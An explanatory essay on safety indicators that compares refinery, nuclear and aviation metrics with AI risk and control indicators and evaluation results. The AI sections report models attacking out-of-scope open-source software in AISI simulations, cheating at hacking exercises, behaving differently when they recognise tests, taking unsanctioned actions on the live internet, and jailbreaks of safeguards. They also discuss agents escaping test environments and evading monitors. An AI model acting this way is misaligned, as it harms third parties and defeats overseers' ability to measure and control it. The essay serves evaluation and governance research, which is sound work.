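On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid poured out of a vent stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which exploded. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, according to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the report of the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB).

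BP tracked its injury rate, which was improving. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel, concluded that BP had mistaken this improvement for evidence that it was controlling the risk of major accidents, and that the injury figures had helped to create "a false sense of confidence."

Personal injuries and process accidents have different causes. Slips, falls and vehicle accidents usually hurt one person at a time. Process safety means keeping dangerous materials and energy contained, so it depends on such things as corrosion control, alarms and pressure valves. A refinery could halve its injuries with better handrails and stricter driving rules and still have a tower whose level gauge sticks. Because falls are common and explosions are rare, the injury rate mostly reflects falls.

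The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which inspects American workplaces, had made a similar mistake. The CSB found that it had concentrated on sites with high injury rates and paid less attention to rarer, catastrophic accidents, according to CBS News.

Better warnings were available. The unit that exploded had a long history of releases and fires, according to CSB's *Investigation Digest*, and the refinery had two other fatal incidents in 2004. A 2002 study had warned of a major accident at the site. But these warnings look clearer in hindsight, and measuring how well they predict an explosion would require counting the refinery units with similar histories that never exploded.

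### Four tiers of events

The American Petroleum Institute (API) later acknowledged that, before the accident, the oil industry had no standard measure of process safety and some companies judged it by their injury rates. The CSB and the Baker Panel called for better measures. API responded with *Recommended Practice 754*, now in its third edition, which sorts indicators into four tiers. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an engineers' organisation, explains the tiers in its *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022).

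| Tier | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with greater consequences | A fire that costs the company at least $100,000, or an official evacuation of the neighbourhood |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A fire that costs between $2,500 and $100,000 |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | An emergency shutdown system has to step in |
| 4 | Operating discipline and management | Inspectors find how often crews skip a required check |

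Companies turn the counts in the top two tiers into rates:

rate = events ÷ hours worked × 200,000

The rate is the number of events per 200,000 hours worked, which is about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. A refinery with two Tier 1 events in 4 million working hours has a rate of 0.1. If builders then work another million hours on a new office there and their hours are included, the rate falls to 0.08 although the refinery is no safer. Hours worked are easy to count, but the danger depends more on how much flammable material the plant handles.

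Each Tier 1 event also gets a severity score, with up to 27 points in each of five categories. The death of one worker scores 9 points and the deaths of two or more score 27, so the 15 deaths at Texas City would score the same as two.

Keim, testifying to the CSB for the petroleum institute, said that organisations can compare themselves on an indicator only if it has a precise definition that they all apply consistently. Tiers 1 and 2 have standard definitions and are suitable for public reporting. Each company defines its own indicators for Tiers 3 and 4 and uses them internally. The public can therefore compare companies on releases that have already happened, but not on the earlier warnings.

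### Pairing two indicators for each safeguard

In *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), also known as HSG254, the British regulator HSE asks a company to choose a few critical safeguards and give each one both a leading and a lagging indicator. HSE calls this "dual assurance."

A company worried about overfilling a storage tank might apply the guide's six steps as follows. It puts someone in charge, with support from senior managers, and identifies overfilling as something that can go wrong. It then states that the safeguard should keep the liquid from rising above a safe level, and uses the number of times the liquid does so as the lagging indicator. Next, the company works out which parts of the safeguard have to function, such as the high-level alarm, and sets a leading indicator for them, such as the share of alarm tests done on time and passed. It also sets a tolerance, perhaps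 98 percent, below which a manager must investigate. The last two steps are to collect the data and to review whether the indicators are still the right ones.

HSE's lagging indicators can include events in which nobody was hurt and nothing leaked, if an important safeguard failed. Such events matter because whether a failure ends in a minor spill or a catastrophe often depends on chance.

The two indicators are more informative together than separately. If the alarm passes every test but the tank keeps overfilling, the tests are probably checking the wrong thing. If staff skip the tests and the tank has never overfilled, the company may just have been lucky.

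HSE's guidance is voluntary, although its inspectors may refer to it as good practice. The company acts first on a poor reading, and the guidance sets no level at which HSE must step in.

### Do the process safety indicators predict accidents?

The tiers are based on the idea that minor events come before major ones. *Predict Incidents with Process Safety Performance Indicators*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), suggests that a rise in minor events might mean a more serious one is imminent. Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) is more cautious, saying that lagging measures do not necessarily predict future losses of control, and that leading measures are "not predictive of the future" either.

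Both positions are professional judgements. Under the second, a company with good figures cannot claim a known reduction in the chance of a disaster, but the indicators still have some use. A failed alarm test, for example, shows that a tank has lost some of its protection, whether or not anyone can predict when it will overfill.

Changes in definitions make the trend harder to interpret. In 2021 the two American bodies moved outdoor spills of strong acids and bases from Tier 1 to Tier 2, and stopped counting spills of moderate acids and bases in Tier 2. They had a reasonable case, since such spills tend to do less damage than releases of toxic or flammable materials. CCPS admits that the change may reduce the number of reported events without reducing the amount spilled. An analyst who didn't know about the change could mistakenly attribute the drop in reported events to a safety programme.

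Companies can also influence how an event is classified under fixed thresholds. A fire estimated to cost $95,000 falls into Tier 2, and the company makes the estimate. Releases are measured by how much escapes in any one hour, so a slow leak can go uncounted. The guide closes one loophole by telling companies to assume that a release took one hour if they cannot establish how long it lasted. People may also disagree about who should write such rules. According to Keim's slides, all three labour members of the committee that drafted the practice withdrew in August 2009.

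### Colours and precursors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) connects its indicators directly to what the regulator does next. Under the Reactor Oversight Process, which began in 2000, each plant reports a set of performance indicators every quarter, and each indicator gets a colour. One of them is the rate of unplanned shutdowns:

rate = unplanned shutdowns in the past year ÷ hours the reactor ran × 7,000

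A rate of up to 3 is green, above 3 is white, above 6 is yellow and above 25 is red. A reactor with three unplanned shutdowns in 8,000 hours has a rate of 2.6, so its indicator is green. A fourth shutdown would raise the rate to 3.5 and turn the indicator white.

The NRC also assigns colours to inspectors' findings. For faults that affect the reactor, the colour depends on how much the fault raised the yearly chance of core damage, in which the nuclear fuel overheats and starts to melt. An increase of less than 1 in a million is green, and an increase of more than 1 in 10,000 is red. A published table sets the response. One white result brings an extra inspection, worse combinations bring wider inspections and meetings with senior officials, and the NRC does not let a plant in the last column run.

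The same agency's Accident Sequence Precursor programme asks how close an event came to core damage. Analysts put the event into a computer model of the plant, mark the equipment that failed, and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed as well:

chance of core damage given the event = sum, over every path to core damage, of the chance that all remaining safeguards on that path fail

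If the event was a fault that lasted for months, analysts subtract the plant's ordinary risk over the same period. An event counts as a precursor if the resulting probability is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, had one of the highest results. In March 2002, workers discovered that acid from leaking coolant had eaten a hole through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless steel liner less than a centimetre thick held in the pressure. The analysts combined this with other faults, including one that could have let debris block the flow of emergency cooling water. They estimated that the faults had added about 6 in 1,000 to the chance of core damage over the previous year.

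In a simplified version of the calculation with invented inputs, if the liner had a 20 percent chance of bursting within the year, and emergency cooling then had a 3 percent chance of failing, the chance of core damage would be 0.2 × 0.03, or 6 in 1,000. The real analysis added up many paths. A result of 6 in 1,000 means that about one in 170 plants in the same condition would have had a core damage accident.

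Davis-Besse's performance indicators had been green. One of them measured coolant leakage, but it tracked large, sudden losses, and the dangerous leak went on for years at a rate far too low to reach the threshold. The NRC rated the finding red only after the workers had found the hole.

The best evidence that precursors can reveal how a disaster could happen comes from the same plant. In September 1977, a relief valve at Davis-Besse stuck open and operators, misled by their instruments, cut the flow of emergency water. The reactor was at low power and they discovered the problem in time. Eighteen months later, almost the same sequence melted about half of the core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there had not been warned about the Davis-Besse incident. But one accident cannot show that the programme's probabilities are accurate. No American power reactor has suffered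 core damage since, so nobody can check whether events rated at 1 in 1,000 lead to core damage once in 1,000 times.

The colours have also become less informative. The NRC set many of the boundaries between green and white so that about 95 percent of plants would have been green in the mid-1990s. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2006 that fewer than 1 percent of indicator readings were outside the green band and that about 97 percent of inspection findings were green. This was partly because plants had become more reliable, but an indicator that is green almost everywhere cannot help an inspector decide which plant to visit.

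Some indicator definitions can be gamed. One indicator counts large unplanned changes in power, but a change is "planned" if the operator waits at least 72 hours after discovering the problem to make it. An operator can therefore keep a change out of the count by waiting, even when acting at once would be safer.

### Confidential reports and flight data

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier and had told its own airline, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

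The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports in 1976. NASA staff read each report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), remove names and other identifying details, and alert people who can fix the hazards. A report of a confusing chart, for example, might lead to a warning and then a new chart.

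Pilots also get limited immunity. If a pilot breaks a rule inadvertently and files a report within 10 days, the FAA generally waives the fine or suspension. The waiver excludes accidents, crimes, deliberate violations and pilots with another recent violation. Immunity encourages people to report, and they have reason to believe the promise because NASA is independent.

The system is good for discovering hazards, but NASA warns that the number of reports cannot show how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary. Immunity can also distort the mix of reports. Pilots have the strongest reason to file when the FAA's radar may already have recorded their mistake, so better radar could produce more reports without any change in how pilots fly.

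Flight-data monitoring fills part of this gap. Airliners record hundreds of measurements, and the airline's software compares those from every flight with set limits. If an aircraft is too fast or too high shortly before landing, the software logs an unstable approach. Analysts calculate the rate of unstable approaches per 1,000 flights, and the airline may change its training or ask air traffic controllers to change a procedure. At many airlines, only a trusted intermediary, often from the pilots' union, can identify the crew and speak to them. The FAA has agreed not to use data from approved programmes to punish pilots, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

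Unstable approaches seem to be dangerous. The Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit, found them in about two-thirds of 76 landing accidents and serious incidents between 1984 and 1997, and its later work suggests that only 3 to 4 percent of all approaches are unstable. Together, these figures imply that an unstable approach is roughly 50 times as likely as a stable one to end in an accident or serious incident, though nearly all unstable approaches still end safely. The estimate is rough because the two figures come from different periods.

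Incident counts have been much less useful for finding the most dangerous airline. The statisticians Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang compared large American carriers in the 1990s and found that those with more non-fatal incidents had, if anything, a slightly lower risk of passenger deaths. This pattern could be chance, because there were so few fatal crashes, or it could mean that careful airlines report more incidents.

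Monitoring can also change behaviour in unwelcome ways. If the software flags hard landings, a pilot may float further down the runway to touch down gently, which leaves less room to stop.

### Risk and control indicators for AI developers

Campos and colleagues proposed a comparable system for AI, which Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) use in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The system has two types of indicator. A key risk indicator is a measurable stand-in for the level of risk, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill. A key control indicator is a measurable stand-in for how well a safeguard works, such as how long hired attackers need to get past the model's filters.

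A capability threshold and a safeguard threshold together form a rule. To use invented numbers, a developer might state that if a model completes 40 percent of a set of difficult hacking tasks, its filters must withstand expert attackers for at least 200 hours. If the developer cannot meet the safeguard threshold, it should pause development or deployment until it can. A rule of this form would let an outsider check whether the developer had kept its word.

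HSE's leading and lagging indicators both check the same safeguard, so a mismatch between them exposes a bad measurement. The AI pair instead sets how strong a safeguard must be for a given level of danger, and doesn't show whether the safeguard then works in ordinary use. If the hired attackers were less skilled than real criminals, both AI thresholds could appear to be met while criminals got through. Developers could fix this by adding a lagging indicator for each control, such as the number of harmful requests that got past the filters and were discovered later.

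The thresholds also need to be based on a stated risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues want risk modelling to show that meeting the control threshold keeps the remaining risk below that tolerance. The NRC can do this because it expresses very different faults as a change in the chance of core damage. AI developers have no such common unit. All 12 companies in the study scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, and their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable." Without a stated tolerance, nobody can justify setting a threshold at 200 hours rather than 100.

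*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) suggests more detailed risk indicators called precursory capabilities, which are smaller skills that a model must have before it can do something dangerous. Pistillo wants standards bodies to agree on a list of them, so that every company tests for the same ones and gets an earlier warning than a single threshold would give.

Precursory capabilities have a similar name to the nuclear programme's precursors but measure something different. A nuclear precursor is an event at a real plant, and the analysis produces a probability. A precursory capability shows only that a model has completed one more step towards being able to do harm, not how likely anyone is to use the skill or whether safeguards would stop them. A model that reached the dangerous ability by a route not on the list would also not trigger the warning.

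### Matching the four tiers to AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ, because finding out that a policy will not transfer is also a lesson. Likewise, comparing indicator systems can be useful even when it shows that an indicator will not transfer to AI.

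To work as well as the best indicators in the older industries, an AI indicator would have to track a smaller event whose path to catastrophe is known, and measure it against a denominator, as aviation does with the number of flights. Its definition would also have to stay the same from year to year, and at least some of its data would have to come from outside the developer's control.

| Tier and AI equivalent | Known accident path | Denominator | Stable definition | Data the developer does not control |
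|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Harm: injuries or costly damage that a model helped to cause | Only for some kinds of harm | No measure of total AI use | Fairly stable for deaths and money | Yes, from hospitals, police and insurers |
| 2. Containment failure: stolen model weights, or an agent that escapes its test environment | Plausible, but never completed | Possible for test runs, harder for theft | Not yet | Sometimes, if the victim notices |
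| 3. Challenge to a safeguard: a monitor has to stop an agent | Plausible for some challenges | Yes, requests or runs | No, it changes with the safeguard | Rarely |
| 4. Upkeep of safeguards: the share of monitoring alerts that staff review on time | Indirect | Yes, the alerts due for review | Yes, if the task stays the same | Only with outside access |

Harm is the easiest tier to define, but counting the wrong harms would repeat BP's mistake. Public AI incident databases mix all kinds of harm, so their totals, like an injury rate, could fall while the danger of a major cyberattack grew. A useful Tier 1 would count only harms that share a cause with the catastrophes in the laws, such as damage from a cyberattack that an AI agent carried out on its own. It would also need a scale that keeps rising with the severity of the harm, because the refinery score would give two deaths and 50 deaths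 the same number of points.

Containment failure is the closest parallel to a leak at a refinery, and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would belong in this tier. Giving such an event a conditional probability, as the NRC does, would be difficult because the inputs are hard to estimate. Nuclear analysts know roughly how often a pump fails to start because plants have started similar pumps thousands of times. An AI agent, unlike a pump, may also look for ways around the next safeguard. If it has already defeated one monitor, it is probably more likely than average to defeat a second one built in a similar way. Multiplying the two monitors' ordinary failure rates would then underestimate the chance that both fail. For example, if each monitor misses 1 attack in 100, both would miss 1 in 10,000 if their failures were independent, but 1 in 200 if the second misses half of the attacks that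 get past the first.

Challenges to safeguards are more frequent, so they could provide enough data to show a trend. Developers could count how many times per million runs a monitor had to stop an agent. This is the nearest AI equivalent of flight-data monitoring, because software can check every run. But unlike a measurement of an aircraft's speed, the count depends on a monitor that the developer can quickly change. Making the monitor less sensitive would lower the count without making the agents safer. The developer could test each new version of the monitor on the same set of recorded runs to measure how much of a change in the count came from the monitor.

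Upkeep meets more of the conditions than the other tiers. The share of alerts that staff review within a day has a clear denominator, and developers could define it in the same way for years. It would also quickly show if a busy company was neglecting its safeguards. It cannot show whether the alerts catch dangerous behaviour, so a developer should pair it with a lagging indicator, such as the number of serious incidents that its monitoring missed. Upkeep indicators are also easy to game, since staff can mark alerts as reviewed without reading them.

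Developers hold most of the data for every tier except harm. American nuclear plants also report their own indicators, but NRC inspectors work at each site and can check the figures. For AI, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside auditors with secure access to companies' private information. It also proposes automated monitoring between the main audits, because an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Of the paper's four levels of assurance, only the highest would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and the top two are not yet feasible.

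AI companies' employees could supply some of the missing data. An engineer who sees colleagues ignoring alerts could report it to a body like NASA's, which would remove the names and warn other developers. The engineer would need protection from the employer as well as the state, because AI companies regard much of this information as secret. Developers would need some protection too, because the reports they encouraged staff to make could otherwise be used to sue them. Aviation keeps that protection narrow, and a similar AI scheme could waive penalties for inadvertent lapses that developers report promptly, but let the state act on deliberate violations and on any incident that hurts people.

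## Capability, propensity and safeguard tests as intermediate outcomes

Testers can examine a frontier model before it harms anybody, so test results are an obvious intermediate outcome when there are no catastrophes to count. Capability tests measure what a model can do, propensity tests measure what it tends to do, and safeguard tests measure how well the filters and monitors around it hold up when somebody tries to get past them. A rule can work well even if it changes the results of only some of these tests.

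Most frontier AI rules do not try to make models less capable. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to describe their safeguards, but not to keep a model's hacking scores low. A rising score shows that the hazard has grown and that stronger safeguards are needed, but it doesn't show whether the existing safeguards work.

One exception would be a law requiring developers to filter dangerous material out of the training data for biological models, because a capability test would measure directly whether the law was working. Some developers already do this so that the model never learns the material. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in October 2026 that filtering worked in protein models whose weights anyone can download, although further training could sometimes undo it.

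### Combining capability and safeguard results

Suppose a model completes 30 percent of a set of harmful tasks when its safeguards are off, and the safeguards fail to stop 20 percent of harmful requests. A year after a rule takes effect, the newest model completes 60 percent of the tasks, but its safeguards fail only 5 percent of the time. The simplest way to combine the results is to multiply them:

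chance that an attempt succeeds = chance that the safeguards fail × chance that the model then completes the task

The chance falls from 0.20 × 0.30, or 6 percent, to 0.05 × 0.60, or 3 percent. An evaluator who looked only at capability would think it had doubled, and one who looked only at safeguards would think it had fallen by three-quarters. With the old safeguards, the new model's chance would have been 12 percent, so the better safeguards cut it to a quarter of that, whether or not the rule was the reason for them.

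This calculation is for a single attempt, but attackers can try again. If each attempt has an independent chance f of getting past the safeguards, the chance of getting past them at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^n. The table assumes that an attacker who gets through has one chance to complete the task with the model's help.

| Attempts to get past the safeguards | Older model | Newer model |
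|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 percent | 3 percent |
| 5 | 20 percent | 14 percent |
| 12 | 28 percent | 28 percent |
| 20 | 30 percent | 38 percent |

From the 13th attempt onwards, the newer model is more dangerous, despite its better safeguards. An attacker with unlimited attempts eventually gets through, so the danger then depends only on the model's capability. Banning accounts after a few blocked requests may therefore reduce the danger more than improving the filters and letting people keep trying.

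Multiplying the averages also gives the wrong result when the attackers who get past the safeguards are the ones who can do most with the model. Suppose the 5 percent failure rate comes from one attacker in 20 being an expert who always gets through, and the model completes 90 percent of tasks with an expert's guidance. The chance of success across all attackers is then 4.5 percent, rather than the 3 percent obtained by multiplying the averages.

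A model may also do harm that nobody asked for. OpenAI treats malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model as separate pathways to severe cyber harm, each with its own safeguards. For unauthorised actions, the calculation has to include propensity:

chance of harm in one run = chance that the model tries × chance that nothing stops it × chance that it succeeds

### Capability: hacking tests and a biology trial

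AISI tests models' hacking skill on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. One range has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

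A later version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to the news site The Decoder. This doubling is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good versions would show a gap at least this large by chance more than a third of the time. The range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

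AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

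According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a configuration mistake in the test gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, and no human defenders were watching the network. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real, off-the-shelf products and found large improvements on all but the hardest challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved none of the challenges in the "Elite" category.

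All of this happened during SB 53's first year, but none of it is evidence that the law failed. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so its results show the capabilities that the safeguards have to contain, but not how often a criminal using the public version would succeed.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly what people can do with a model's help. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to also use leading AI models without their safety filters. Nobody taught the participants any laboratory techniques.

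| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2 percent) | 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8 percent | 55.3 percent |

The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with AI having more than doubled the completion rate or cut it by three-quarters. People with AI did get further, with a larger share of them reaching 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis added later, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

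The trial's great strength is its comparison group, which shows what AI added to what people could already do with the internet. But it tested models from mid-2025, so it doesn't settle what newer models can do. A similar trial could measure how much help the models' filters prevent by adding a third group that uses the same models with the filters on. Researchers would need about 750 people in each group, roughly ten times as many as Hong and colleagues had, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the completion rate from 6 to 3 percent.

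### Propensity: what models do when they have a choice

AISI's most detailed propensity test followed several incidents in 2026 in which models attacked real systems during security exercises. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 simulated exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be available by accident. The instructions listed the systems the model was allowed to attack, and the researchers counted how often it instead attacked somebody else's open-source software to try to reach its target. Other AI models simulated the network and the people on it, so no attack reached anyone real.

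GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete attack of this kind in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had turned off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such behaviour. Some runs ended before the model had finished trying, so the true rates in these scenarios may be higher. AISI tested GPT-5.5 on a smaller set of scenarios.

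The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often Astra completed an attack. In the ten scenarios where it had misbehaved most in early testing, it completed an attack in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. A law that led companies to write clearer instructions could therefore reduce this behaviour without any change to the model. An evaluator who didn't know that the wording had changed might attribute the reduction to better training.

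OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models the other way round, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate restrictions. In a simulation of 54,218 tasks, OpenAI recorded 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol, according to the security company Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. But Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol.

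Both findings can be correct, because propensity depends on the situation. Astra had about 6 flags per 10,000 tasks. If one task in 10,000 resembled AISI's scenarios, Astra's 29.2 percent attack rate would add only about 0.3 flags per 10,000 tasks, which would barely change OpenAI's total. A model can behave better on average and worse in rare, dangerous situations. An evaluator concerned with catastrophes needs results from those situations and an estimate of how often they arise.

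One kind of misconduct is also a poor guide to another. The Decoder reported that in separate AISI tests, five models broke the rules of hacking exercises in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of runs. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at similar rates, 11.4 and 12.6 percent, but only Sol went on to attack outside software in the September simulation. An evaluator who used the cheating rate as a general measure of obedience would have missed this difference.

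### Safeguards: how long attackers need

AISI also poses as an attacker and tries to get a model to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. It looks for a "universal jailbreak", a single technique that works on a wide range of harmful requests, and records how long an expert needs to find one. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert defeated the older system's biological safeguards in 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. Defeating the newer system's safeguards took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new technique.

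AISI nevertheless defeated the safeguards of every system it tested. The improvement was also uneven. Basic techniques still defeated the safeguards of some recent systems, and safeguards against biological misuse were usually stronger than those against other misuse. An evaluator who tracked only the best-defended system in the best-defended category would greatly overestimate how much safeguards had improved overall.

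More capable models did not reliably have stronger safeguards. In data from a public competition, AISI found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in how well models resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). It concluded that safeguards depend mainly on how much effort a company puts into them. This finding is useful for evaluating laws because a law can change a company's effort. If safeguards improved automatically as models became more capable, better results after a law took effect would be very weak evidence that the law had worked.

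Safeguard tests are therefore the most promising of the three kinds for showing that a rule is working, but they can't establish on their own that the rule caused an improvement. The 40-fold improvement AISI reported came before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Companies were already strengthening their safeguards without it, so an evaluator would have to show that the law made safeguards improve faster or in more areas.

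If attackers are persistent, the time an expert needs to get past safeguards is a better measure than a refusal rate, because it includes repeated attempts. But seven hours is not long for a criminal group prepared to spend months on an attack, and once somebody publishes a successful technique, others may need only minutes. The measure can also go out of date suddenly. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which could make the time a human expert needs much less relevant.

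Refusal rates are easier to collect, but they can improve while the danger rises. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the failure rate fell from 41 to 8.5 percent. Astra also solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while Sol never did. Multiplying each model's failure rate by its solve rate gives a chance of success close to zero for Sol and 8.5 percent for Astra, so the danger from this hazard would have risen despite much better safeguards.

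That 8.5 percent is not a valid estimate, because the two tests used different tasks. An attack that takes 15 hours also gives the safeguards many chances to detect it. To get a usable figure, testers would have to run the same attacks with the safeguards on and then off. They would also need to check how many legitimate requests the safeguards block, because a model that refused every request would otherwise get a perfect score.

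### What medicine learned about surrogate endpoints

In medical research, a surrogate endpoint is an intermediate outcome that stands in for the one researchers care about. The best-known warning about relying on surrogate endpoints is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die if they had frequent irregular heartbeats. Doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats, believing this would save lives.

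The CAST researchers first checked that a drug suppressed each patient's irregular heartbeats. They then randomly assigned about 1,500 of the patients for whom it had worked to take encainide, flecainide or a placebo. Although the drugs had improved the surrogate outcome, irregular heartbeats, they more than doubled the death rate. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

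Irregular heartbeats really did predict death, so correlation with the final outcome is not enough to make a surrogate reliable. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter condition:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

Doctors who know a patient's surrogate result should learn nothing more about the patient's chance of dying from finding out whether the patient received the treatment. In CAST, the count of irregular beats failed this condition because the drugs affected survival in some way that the count did not capture. In practice, researchers validate a surrogate by collecting many trials that measured both it and the final outcome, and checking whether treatments with a larger effect on one also had a larger effect on the other.

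Nobody can check whether a rule's effect on test results predicts its effect on AI catastrophes, because there are no catastrophes to compare with the results. Even if there were a few, evaluators would need several rules with different effects on safeguards, and enough catastrophes under each rule to compare them. The relationship between test results and catastrophes might then change with the next generation of models.

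A rule could also improve an AI safeguard score while increasing the danger, much as the drugs did. This could happen in three ways that a test of a model's filters would not detect. A company with better filters may feel able to release a more dangerous model to more people. Strict filters may push criminals towards open-weight models, which have weaker protections that users can remove. Filters that block hacking requests can also hinder people who repair security flaws.

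In biology, a good written plan could be a misleading surrogate for laboratory success. AISI found that novices who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who used only the internet. But in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, slightly fewer people completed the core tasks with AI than without it. The two studies used different people and tasks, and AISI reports that novices in its own unpublished laboratory studies did succeed at hard tasks with AI. Still, writing a plan and carrying it out are different skills, and AI may improve one more than the other.

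Researchers can at least check whether test results predict harms that are common enough to count. For instance, they could see whether systems whose safeguards take experts longer to defeat are involved in fewer frauds per million users. If they found no relationship, that time would be a doubtful guide to rarer harms too. A relationship would be encouraging, but it might not hold for an attacker who is trying to kill thousands of people and has far more patience than a fraudster.

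### Models that recognise tests

Test results can also mislead because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem known as evaluation awareness. During one OpenAI training run in 2025, the share of tests that the model identified as tests in its written reasoning rose from 2 to 20.6 percent.

Suppose that a model misbehaves in 10 percent of situations that it takes to be real, but never when it recognises a test. Its measured rate of misbehaviour will be 9.8 percent if it recognises 2 percent of tests, but 7.9 percent if it recognises 20.6 percent of them. The measured rate falls by almost a fifth, although the model behaves the same as before in ordinary use. An evaluator who compared these two results before and after a law would see a false improvement.

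Some experimental evidence supports this effect. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported in 2025 that models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning showed awareness of being tested, and more when the researchers removed that awareness. Written reasoning may also understate the problem, since a model could recognise a test without writing that down.

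AISI's simulation may have had the opposite problem. Souly and colleagues found that Astra sometimes justified an attack by pointing to signs that its surroundings were simulated. If it attacked because it thought nobody would be hurt, the 29.2 percent rate would overstate how often it would attack real software. But its reasoning may have been an excuse. In one run, Astra claimed that a string was fake because it had 63 characters instead of 64, when it had 64. It also attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real. The researchers couldn't say how much of the increase from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra was due to simulation awareness.

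Testers can respond by making simulations more realistic. AISI gave the models running its simulation better tools and let them go back and correct mistakes that the tested model had noticed. This helps for a while, but models are getting better at spotting mistakes. AISI found that its transcript-analysis software had missed some of Astra's remarks about being in a simulation, because Astra's reasoning was so different from that of earlier models.

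Real incidents provide a check that doesn't depend on how realistic a test is. For example, the 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI recorded in July 2026 took place on the live internet, in 10 of its 122 runs, so models do sometimes behave this way outside a simulation. AISI attributed 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to GPT-5.6 Sol with its filters off. But AISI was uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people, according to a passage from its technical paper quoted by the software developer Willison. This uncertainty matters less for estimating risk than it might seem, because a model that mistakes a real company for part of a test can do just as much damage.

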